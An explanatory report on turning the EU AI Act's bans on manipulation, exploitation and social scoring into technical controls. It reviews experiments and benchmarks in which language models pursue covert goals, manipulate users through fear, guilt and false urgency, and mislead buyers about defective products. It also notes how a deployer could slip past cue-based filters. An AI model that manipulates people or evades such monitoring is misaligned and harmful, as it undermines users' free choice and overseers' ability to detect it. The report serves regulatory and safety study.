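# Turning bans on AI manipulation and social scoring into technical controls

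## What the bans require and what software can observe

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems carry few duties or none, while "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, must meet detailed requirements. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Point (a) covers harmful manipulation. Point (b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Point (c) covers social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or characteristics and treats some worse because of the rating. AI companies forbid similar conduct in their usage policies, the contractual rules on what customers may do with their models.

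These bans are hard to automate because whether someone has broken one depends on what a system was for, how it affected a person's decision and what happened to that person afterwards. Software that enforces a ban instead works from records such as conversation text, database fields and account activity. Designers of a technical control have to decide which of these records can stand in for each legal condition, and accept that the records will sometimes be misleading.

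The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own activity. One company can be both. The fullest official reading of the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) (the Guidelines). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission wants authorities to judge each case on its facts and read the bans narrowly, because the bans carry the Act's highest fines.

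### The conditions of each ban

A practice breaks the ban in point (a) only if it meets four conditions. Someone must place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, the distorted behaviour must do significant harm, either to the person whose decision it was or to somebody else, or at least be reasonably likely to.

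The Guidelines add to these elements a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition. That seems the right way to count when designing a control, because the other elements can all be present without the link. For example, a customer might decide to take out a ruinous loan, receive a manipulative message the next day, and then take out the loan and lose money.

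The techniques differ in how much evidence they leave. A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, for instance through an image shown too briefly to notice, and a program can search a video for such frames. A purposefully manipulative technique aims to steer people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias or a personal weakness. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Recognising that deception requires knowing who is really speaking, which may not be clear from the audio alone.

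Whether a practice causes material distortion depends on what the person would have decided without it. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that the practice was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. The authority usually considers the average member of the group that the system targets, but if the system tailors its influence to one person, it may consider that person instead. This option is important for chatbots because they can write a different message for every user.

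Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Guidelines list factors for deciding whether it is significant: its severity, how many people it affects, whether it accumulates, how vulnerable the victims are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant. Psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up slowly, so a single conversation can look harmless even when it is part of a harmful series.

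Point (b) has the same conditions as point (a) on market or use, distortion, harm and causation, but the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than use a particular technique. Extreme poverty counts, and temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness or unemployment may count too. Loneliness does not count because anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits it may still break point (a). Point (b) also does not require the system to appreciably impair an informed decision, because these groups are already less able to protect themselves. If both points seem to apply, the dominant feature of the practice determines which one is used. Point (b) applies if the practice targets one of the listed groups, and point (a) if it would work on anybody.

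The Guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to do them significant harm, but does not correct it. Evidence of that knowledge is found in e-mails and test reports, not in the system's output.

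Point (c) covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. For the ban to apply, the resulting social score, which may be a number, a ranking or a label, must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, or be capable of leading to it. That treatment must also either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A municipality that withdraws benefits because residents returned library books late would meet both of these alternative conditions.

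Point (c) requires that people fare worse than others, for instance because an agency singles them out for inspection, but not that they suffer significant harm. The ban can apply even if the score is only one cause of the treatment, and even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. This ban looks easier to turn into a technical control than the other two, since a score and its inputs are data that someone can list. The difficulty is in applying the words "unrelated" and "disproportionate", which later sections test against real scores.

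### Objective or effect

A control that looks only for bad intentions can miss violations, because the ban covers systems that distort behaviour "with the objective, or the effect" of doing so. Under the Guidelines, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient to meet that condition but not necessary. For example, a provider might build a well-being chatbot to help people live healthily. If the chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the system breaks point (a) unless the provider took suitable precautions.

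A model can also learn manipulative techniques that no person designed. It may learn them from training data full of manipulation. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, if manipulative answers get good ratings.

The word "purposefully" is hard to reconcile with all this. The Commission reads it as describing the technique, which must be designed for manipulation or objectively aim at it, and accepts that the system may deploy such a technique on its own. However, manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Hallucinations, the false statements that a model generates without anyone intending them, may also fall outside it if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system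 away from sensitive uses such as health or elections. The boundary between incidental behaviour and a learned technique is not obvious, and a tendency that appears in one conversation out of ten thousand could count as either.

A filter that catches customers who ask a model to write manipulative messages therefore covers only part of the ban. Covering the rest requires testing how the system behaves with ordinary users who did not ask for such messages. Product documents help little because, as the Commission notes, a manipulative objective usually does not appear in the instructions or sales material.

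### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

Point (a) does not ban lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, people who persuade act openly, give relevant and accurate information, may appeal to emotion as well as reason, and leave others able to weigh the matter and refuse. Manipulation is mostly covert, exploits weaknesses or biases, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

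Two of the Commission's examples show that the difference between persuasion and manipulation may barely appear on screen. A company that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support is persuading them, but the same software could be used to manipulate them if the company did this secretly and offered higher prices when a customer was most likely to buy. Likewise, a language course may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees. A classifier that reads only the message can detect threats or contradictory claims, but not what the customer knew or agreed to beforehand.

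Ordinary advertising is not manipulation merely because AI personalises it, and compliance with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour. Some plainly manipulative systems are also lawful because they are unlikely to do significant harm. One of the Guidelines' examples is security training that sends staff fake phishing messages. A good training message looks like a real attack, so any filter that checks only wording will treat the two the same.

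### Precautions and enforcement

Precautions bear on whether the ban applies, so a technical control is evidence of the company's care as well as a possible way to prevent harm. The Guidelines encourage companies to explain how a system works and what its limits are, give users control, comply with other relevant law, and follow good industry practice. They also call on providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude banned uses in their contracts. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. The Commission also says that a provider's search for misuse should not become general monitoring of its deployers. Harm does not count against the provider or deployer if it comes from outside the system and neither could reasonably foresee or control it.

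Market surveillance authorities designated by each member state enforce Article 5, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive responsibility for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, particularly for sectors with their own supervisors, and national authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's group. So the AI Office would normally supervise a model developer's own chatbot, and a national authority would normally supervise a lender's chatbot that runs on that developer's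 model.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For EU institutions it is €1.5 million.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the Commission has given two different dates for the start of enforcement. Its Guidelines put the start of penalties and supervision at 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the list of bans, dates the enforcement rules from 2 August 2026 and adds that member states were still designating their authorities in May 2026. People affected by a banned practice did not have to wait for either date, since they can rely on the bans directly in national courts and ask for an injunction.

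As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision under points (a), (b) or (c), which is unsurprising four months after the later date. For the same review, which also drew on 3,791 reported AI incidents, member states told the Commission that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. Companies therefore design their controls around the Commission's hypothetical examples for now.

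### Kinds of control and how they err

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a message designed to frighten a pensioner into paying. Refusal depends on what the conversation reveals, so a user who leaves out the purpose may get the text anyway. A classifier is a separate program that assigns an input, an output or a whole conversation to a category such as "breaks the policy". The company can then block it or send it to a reviewer. Some classifiers are LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to label text in place of human raters.

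Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations or over weeks of activity, usually after the event. An account ban cuts off the person or organisation behind the text. Data rules restrict which information a system may use, for example by keeping social-media activity out of a credit score. Product limits, such as a minimum age or the removal of a feature, change the product for everyone. The July 2026 amendment names several of these measures, including refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, in connection with tools that make sexual images.

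All controls of this sort sometimes flag harmless items as violations (false positives) and sometimes let violations through (false negatives). How troublesome the false positives are depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are violations.

Suppose a company handles one million conversations, and 1,000 of them break the rules. Its classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It therefore flags 900 violations and 9,990 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If only 100 conversations broke the rules, the same classifier's flags would be correct less than 1% of the time. A reviewer can sort through such flags at some expense, but automatically banning the flagged accounts would mostly hit innocent customers.

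The company could require stronger evidence before the classifier flags anything, which would usually reduce false positives but let more violations through. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem of measuring error, which requires correctly labeled examples. Raters who have only transcripts cannot tell whether a conversation caused significant harm, so they label something related, such as "uses pressure tactics". A classifier can match those labels perfectly and still provide little evidence of whether anyone broke Article 5.

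### A chatbot that sells loans to people in debt

In a hypothetical case, a lender builds a sales chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. The lender is the deployer, and it is also the provider of the chatbot system if it puts the chatbot into service under its own name. In the table below, "model's provider" means the company that supplies the underlying model. A customer who has missed two rent payments asks how to cover the third. The chatbot replies that a loan is available at a special rate, the offer ends tonight, and most people in this position accept. The customer borrows and is further in debt within three months.

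Whether this breaks point (a) or (b) depends on facts outside the reply. The deadline may be real or invented. The lender may have chosen this customer because of the missed rent, or the customer may have found the website on their own. The loan might have been cheaper than the alternatives. Point (c) also applies if the lender uses a social score to set the price. The table assumes the model runs on its provider's servers and the provider may inspect the traffic. If the lender runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the second column is nearly empty.

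| Legal condition | Model's provider could observe | Lender could observe | Regulator could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use (a, b, c) | Traffic from the lender's account and the instructions it gives the model | The whole product | The live chatbot, by trying it out |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique (a) | The wording, but not whether the deadline is real | The wording, the true terms and the sales targets | Complaints and test chats; the true terms on request |
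| Exploitation of a vulnerability (b) | Debt that the customer or the lender's instructions mention | Credit files, missed payments and the rule for choosing whom to contact | The same files and rule, on request |
| Material distortion (a, b) | That the customer agreed, with nothing to compare it to | Acceptance rates under different wordings, if it tests them | The likely effect on an average customer in debt, with expert help |
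| Significant harm (a, b) | Almost nothing after the chat ends | Arrears, fees and defaults on its own loans | Complaints, plus records from debt advisers and other lenders |
| Causal link (a, b) | Very little | Later arrears among customers who received different wordings | The lender's figures beside customers' own accounts |
| Social score over time (c) | A score, if the lender sends one to the model | The score, its inputs and the period they cover | Records of the data and its sources |
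| Worse treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion (c) | A price or refusal in the reply | Where each data field came from and how the score alters the offer | The lender's justification, and a comparison between customers |

The lender has the best evidence in almost every row, but also the weakest motive to collect some of it. If it never compares the urgent wording with a plain version, there will be no figures on distortion for anyone to request. Regulators can demand information and inspect premises, but they will often start from a complaint, after the money has gone. They have a further advantage under point (c), because the Guidelines place the burden on the provider and the deployer to show, when authorities carry out a check, that the scoring is legitimate, that the data come from a related context and that any worse treatment is justified.

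The available controls have the same gaps. A classifier trained to spot false urgency would flag "the offer ends tonight" even when the offer does end tonight. It would miss a friendly, unhurried recommendation that the chatbot makes only to people who are behind on their rent. If the lender kept data on missed payments from the chatbot, the chatbot would be less able to single out people in trouble, but also less able to warn them against loans they cannot repay. The Commission expressly allows banks to use a client's economic situation as an input, in line with other EU law, when they design the system to protect and support vulnerable people. A product limit avoids part of the problem by letting the chatbot explain loans but not conclude them, and by requiring a separate affordability check before any contract. This would slow the service for every customer, including the many who were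 never at risk.

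## Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has run a study of 10,101 people that makes roughly the kind of comparison the lender in the loan example has little motive to make. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it talk to people about politics, money or health. They recorded what the model wrote and what the people believed and did afterwards. The laboratory was testing its own company's product, but it has published its protocols so that others can repeat the work.

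### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from rational persuasion much as the Commission does, but they hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. They call this wrong process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what a person believes or does and the change is bad for them.

The researchers measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or take some action after talking to the model than after reading a set of information cards. The researchers call this persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy because a good argument in the same conversation might have caused the effect.

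Propensity corresponds roughly to the technique that point (a) of Article 5 requires, and efficacy to material distortion. A company building a control can count cues in text cheaply and before release. If models that use more cues also change more minds, it can use the count as a proxy for efficacy. Otherwise, it has measured the technique but knows little about material distortion.

### The eight cues

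The team began with its own earlier catalogue of manipulative mechanisms. It consulted academics in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the eight cues they thought most threatened a person's ability to deliberate. In the invented examples below, a chatbot has a hidden goal of getting the user to support live facial recognition by the police.

| Cue | Definition in short | Invented example |
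|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or makes one up | "Without these cameras no child in your town is safe." |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel they have acted badly, or will by doing nothing | "If you oppose this, the next victim is on your conscience." |
| Othering and maligning | Sets up an out-group and blames it unfairly | "Only criminals and their friends object." |
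| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in other people or institutions | "The newspapers are hiding the real crime figures." |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You only think your street is quiet. You don't notice things." |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Sign, and burglary will be gone by summer." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes someone to fall in with a group | "All your neighbours have signed. Why haven't you?" |
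| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | "Decide tonight or the chance is lost for good." |

Several of these definitions depend on facts outside the reply. A warning counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates, and blame counts as maligning only if it is unfair. A labeler who knows nothing about crime figures has to guess.

### What the participants did

The nine studies covered three domains in each of three countries: the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). The team recruited people through crowd-work platforms and assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions.

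Under explicit steering, the model received a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to reach it. Under non-explicit steering, it received a covert goal without instructions to use those cues, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The control group turned over cards with short arguments instead of talking to a model, and these arguments also favoured one side.

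All participants first marked a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal of national interest, such as police use of facial recognition in the UK and the US, or a single national minimum wage in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but carried a higher risk of side effects. After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, they marked the scale again.

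Participants could then commit in principle to signing a petition or consulting a financial or health adviser. After that, they could donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The team had made up the groups, funds and supplements, and it debriefed everyone at the end.

The criterion for belief change depended on where a person started. People who already leaned towards the model's goal, or sat exactly at the midpoint of 50, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone at 60 would have to reach 80. People who leaned the other way counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. These thresholds make changes easy to count but don't measure how much a person's thinking changed, since a move from 49 to 51 is a flip while a move from 10 to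 45 doesn't count.

### From head counts to odds ratios

The authors report each result as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, 316 participants under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not. In the control group the figures were 99 and 489. The odds ratio divides the first odds by the second:

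(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 0.9634 ÷ 0.2025 ≈ 4.76

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The ratio here is 4.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.65 to 6.21, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. About 49% of people strengthened their belief after talking to the model and about 17% after reading the cards, so the change was a little under three times as likely with the model, not nearly five times as the odds ratio might suggest. When an outcome is common, as most are in these studies, an odds ratio makes an effect look larger than the percentages do.

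The table gives the ratio for explicit steering first and for non-explicit steering second. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Agreed to act in principle | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
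| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs more reliably than it changed behaviour. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where 62% of people under explicit steering put bonus money into their strategy, compared with 52% of the control group. In the policy studies, about 15% donated after talking to either version of the model and 12% donated after reading the cards. This difference could be due to chance.

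### More cues, similar results

In the current, corrected version of the paper, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering. The figure was still 8.8% when the model was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt.

The 8.8% matters for enforcement because nothing in those instructions mentioned manipulation. A provider that scanned its customers' instructions for requests to manipulate people would have found only a sales or campaign goal and a sensible rule against lying. This fits the Commission's remark that a manipulative objective rarely appears in the paperwork.

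Akbulut and colleagues compared the two steering conditions on all four outcomes in all three domains and found a significant difference in only three of the twelve comparisons: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. None of the four outcomes differed significantly in public policy, the only domain where they counted cues, even though one condition produced more than three times as many cues as the other. They conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful.

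That conclusion seems right, but the table provides a little more evidence of a difference than the significance tests do. In all twelve pairs, the ratio for explicit steering is at least as high as the other ratio. These are not twelve independent results, because the same people appear in several rows, but the pattern is what we would expect from a small real advantage in studies too small to confirm it each time. The safer reading is that the extra cues modestly increased an effect that was mostly present without them.

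The researchers also checked how each cue correlated with outcomes, and found that some cues accompanied more belief change and others less. These correlations can't show that a cue backfired, because a model may, for example, appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting. But they do mean that counting cues and giving each one equal weight is a bad way to predict how a person will be affected.

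It is harder to tell how much of the whole effect was manipulation, because the studies had no group that talked to an openly persuasive chatbot with no covert goal. A chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, which a card cannot, and the authors suggest that in finance the conversation may have helped people engage with technical details. Some participants may therefore have changed their minds because they learned something, not because they were manipulated.

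Participants were themselves poor at detecting manipulation. After the policy conversations, they rated on a five-point scale whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision. The average was 3.64 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering, although the chatbot was working towards somebody else's goal in both cases. They rated the two about equally helpful (4.25 and 4.24). A regulator that relies on complaints would therefore receive few from people like these.

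### Differences between domains and countries

Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. They acknowledge that the stronger health cards may explain some of the difference, and the cards seem to explain a good deal of it. The health cards were focus-group reviews, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their belief, compared with 17% for the finance cards, which were analysts' opinions. Under explicit steering, the share was 59% in health, 56% in public policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. Finance ranks first for flipped beliefs by either measure.

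On health topics, the model given only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in health safeguards kept it close to the information in its instructions and made its conversation dull. If so, safeguards built for another purpose also made the model less persuasive, though nobody tested this directly.

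India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other less often, with 7 of 12 comparisons in the paper's results table not significant. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money in the policy and health studies, yet fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these tests pool the conditions, they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the whole exercise, not that the model influenced one population more than another. For a company that sells one chatbot in 27 member states, a result from one country still may not hold in another.

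### How good the LLM judge was

An LLM judge searched all these conversations for the cues, working from written definitions and a few examples. To check the judge, the team assembled 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some real and some simulated. They gathered 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and added labels from experts and their own staff.

Two to five outside experts labelled each clear case, and the judge's labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time. About 93% of the judge's flags were correct (precision 0.928), and it found about 94% of the cues present (recall 0.938).

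The team then made a harder test. For each cue, it took up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so the set had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply. The updated judge's accuracy fell to 57.3%, where random guessing would score 50%. Because the test was designed to be difficult, this figure doesn't fairly represent the judge's overall accuracy. But human reviewers would mostly see replies that a classifier has already flagged, so this figure is probably more useful than the first for planning a review queue.

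Both sets of figures pool the eight cues, so they would not reveal a judge that detected false urgency well but othering poorly. Without a score for each cue, it is also hard to know whether Gemini used fear, othering and guilt most often or the judge flagged them too readily.

The validation covered only the policy conversations, so the team did not count cues in finance or health. It is therefore unknown how manipulative the replies were in finance, where the odds ratios were highest.

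False positives do not seem to explain most of the 8.8%. The team also simulated conversations in which a second language model played the participant, and the judge flagged 1.9% of replies in the control condition of those simulations. Most of the 8.8% is therefore real, unless the judge is much more likely to wrongly flag replies with a hidden goal. It may be somewhat more likely to do so, because one-sided advocacy produces more borderline cases than ordinary conversation.

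### A filter built on the cues

If a provider ran this judge on live traffic, it would work best against a deployer that tells a model to frighten or shame people. If 30.3% of that deployer's replies contain a cue and the cues occur independently, 84% of five-reply conversations will contain at least one. For a deployer that supplies only a covert goal, the same calculation gives 37%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but a provider that looks at all of a deployer's traffic would still find many cues in either case.

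In ordinary conversations, a flag rate of 1.9% per reply would, on the same assumption, flag about 9% of five-reply conversations, or about 90,000 in every million. Some of those flags would be right, but interrupting that many conversations would annoy a lot of people, and many of the interruptions would fall on honest warnings. Telling a smoker about lung cancer resembles appealing to fear, and saying that a website is unreliable resembles sowing doubt in the environment. Doubt in the environment was more prominent in the simulated control conversations than in the steered ones.

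Blocking individual replies that contain cues might also do little to reduce the model's effect on opinion. When the model had a covert goal, 91% of its replies contained no cues, yet it moved opinion on public policy about as far as the model that used cues freely. No one has tested a model with a covert goal and no cues at all, though that would be a useful experiment.

A deployer would need little skill to evade the filter. They could follow the instructions in the non-explicit condition, which name the goal, forbid lying and leave the method to the model. A more careful deployer could also have the model omit a product's drawbacks, flatter the customer, or recommend a loan only to people in arrears. The eight cues include none of these tactics, and they cover a false statement only if it is a promise, a threat or an invented deadline.

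Whether each of these omissions is a fault depends on how manipulation is defined. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a philosophical paper on designing systems that do not manipulate, compares definitions to searchlights because each one lights up some conduct and leaves the rest in the dark. Klenk gives the example of a health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of a meal they have just ordered. A cue filter would catch that as an appeal to guilt. A filter built on the popular idea that manipulation is hidden influence might let it through, since the shaming is open. That filter would need to detect something the assistant had not disclosed, such as a commercial interest in selling diet food, which does not appear in the text.

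Klenk also warns against the remedy of defining manipulation as broadly as possible. Designers then have to satisfy a long list of requirements, many of which concern harmless behaviour, and a filter built to meet them produces more false positives.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so most tests of manipulative output don't use human participants. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, uses single prompts to test models for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user engaged. It covers some conduct that the eight cues omit, but it doesn't measure whether the patterns work on anyone, and it can't detect manipulation that builds up over a conversation.

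Two benchmarks from June 2026 go further. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, ranging from emotional support to shopping advice. Each model gets a private instruction stating its main objective, then talks for four turns with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that plays a user with a particular personality and weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, a much wider range than Google DeepMind's, including fabrication, faked authority, flattery and fostering dependence. This judge also reads the model's private reasoning, which may reveal an intention that the reply conceals. A provider could also monitor this reasoning in live traffic, but an outside tester often could not see it.

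Four models scored above 30 out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is just as capable and scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

The benchmark appears to contradict Google DeepMind's main finding, but there are good reasons to doubt that its result holds for people. Yue and colleagues scored how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, and this score had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score. If the same were true of people, counting cues would be enough. However, the correlation comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which smooth out the variation between conversations. An LLM also plays the victim, and a judge that has just read a manipulative conversation may be biased towards scoring the user's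 independence as low. Yue and colleagues accept that simulated users may lack the irrationality and complicated resistance of real ones. Google DeepMind's own results also suggest that simulated users are a poor substitute. The share of replies with a cue was higher with artificial participants than with human ones, at 64.5% against 30.3% under explicit steering and 22.3% against 8.8% without it.

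The most common strategies in *CogManip*, such as feigned or tactical behaviour, had little connection with the user's resistance. Fabrication and faked authority were rare, but resistance fell steeply where they appeared. A filter tuned to the most common strategies would therefore target the wrong ones. This result is useful even if the simulated users represent real people poorly.

The team also tried a simple control: telling the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this lowered the scores for fostering dependence and for emotional blackmail by more than a point each, while telling it to secure a particular outcome raised both. With GPT-5.4, both instructions hardly changed the user's resistance. How much a deployer's instructions matter can therefore depend heavily on the model.

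Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether a model that manipulates in one setting also does so in others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including a negotiation, a debate, a hiring-style committee and a sales conversation, and ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five. The rankings would agree if manipulativeness were a stable trait, but their average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

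With only six models, each of these correlations is very rough, and the settings measure quite different things. In one, "manipulation" means keeping tokens back from a common pool. But the average correlation is so near zero that a single manipulation score for a model looks close to meaningless. Akbulut and colleagues reached much the same view from their three domains, and advise developers to test a model in the high-stakes settings where people will use it.

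The sales setting can also be scored without an LLM judge. The model plays a seller and has a record of the product's true features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program checks each answer against the record. Misleading answers depended mainly on product quality. The worse the product was, the more the seller stood to lose by telling the truth, and the more the models misled the buyer. Testing a sales chatbot only on good products would miss this. The method requires the true facts, which the model's provider usually lacks. A lender could already run it on its own chatbot, and a regulator could run it after requesting the loan terms.

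### Significant harm and the safety frameworks

None of this work tests the significant-harm condition of the EU ban. Akbulut and colleagues say that an ethical experiment cannot inflict real harm, so they count outcomes that fall well short of it. The most their participants could lose was a small bonus. The researchers add that minor harms to individuals may become serious across a society, and that a test before release should detect more than the worst cases.

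The experiments give better evidence on material distortion. Because the team assigned people to conditions at random, it could estimate what a group would have decided without the conversation. But the legal test is whether the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The outcome measures record only what people chose, and some of them may have chosen well. The team also left exploitation of vulnerable groups, the subject of point (b), to future research.

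An authority would have to combine this kind of evidence with evidence of harm. For example, an experiment might show that the style of a lender's chatbot leads people to take more financial risk, and the lender's records might show that customers who take that risk often end up in arrears. Together these could support a finding that significant harm was reasonably likely, though neither would on its own.

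The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues read it. They argue that developers should measure the process as well. Before release, a developer can reliably observe only the model's behaviour, and an attempt to manipulate someone may be wrong even if it fails.

Google has already used this research in its release decisions. Earlier results appeared in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes a model at its launch, and in a November 2025 report under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. The propensity figures were first published in the later paper. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas, such as persuasion, in their public documents, but Akbulut and colleagues found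 that standards for testing it are still at an early stage. The choice of measure will affect which models pass. A model that manipulates constantly but badly would pass if only efficacy were limited, and limiting only cues would clear a model that pursues a hidden goal in polite language.

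## Anthropic's scan of 1.5 million Claude conversations

After releasing a model, a provider can study how it affects people by looking at customers' existing conversations, instead of recruiting volunteers as Google DeepMind had to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, in January 2026. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or take actions they would regret.

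The study was done for research rather than enforcement, but a provider that wanted to monitor its service for banned manipulation would probably build something similar, and would face the same kinds of error.

### How the scan worked

The researchers used Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how a language model first reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the task the user asked for. Another program turns each facet into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Finally, a model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

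Clio protects privacy at four points. The model leaves private details out of the facets, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the summaries, and an LLM auditor removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. These layers have no mathematical guarantee, so Anthropic tests them. It also tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio categorized 94% of them correctly.

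Sharma and colleagues added a rating system to this tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233 of the 1.5 million, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales. It also described what the user and Claude had done, and the researchers clustered and summarised these descriptions as with Clio's facets.

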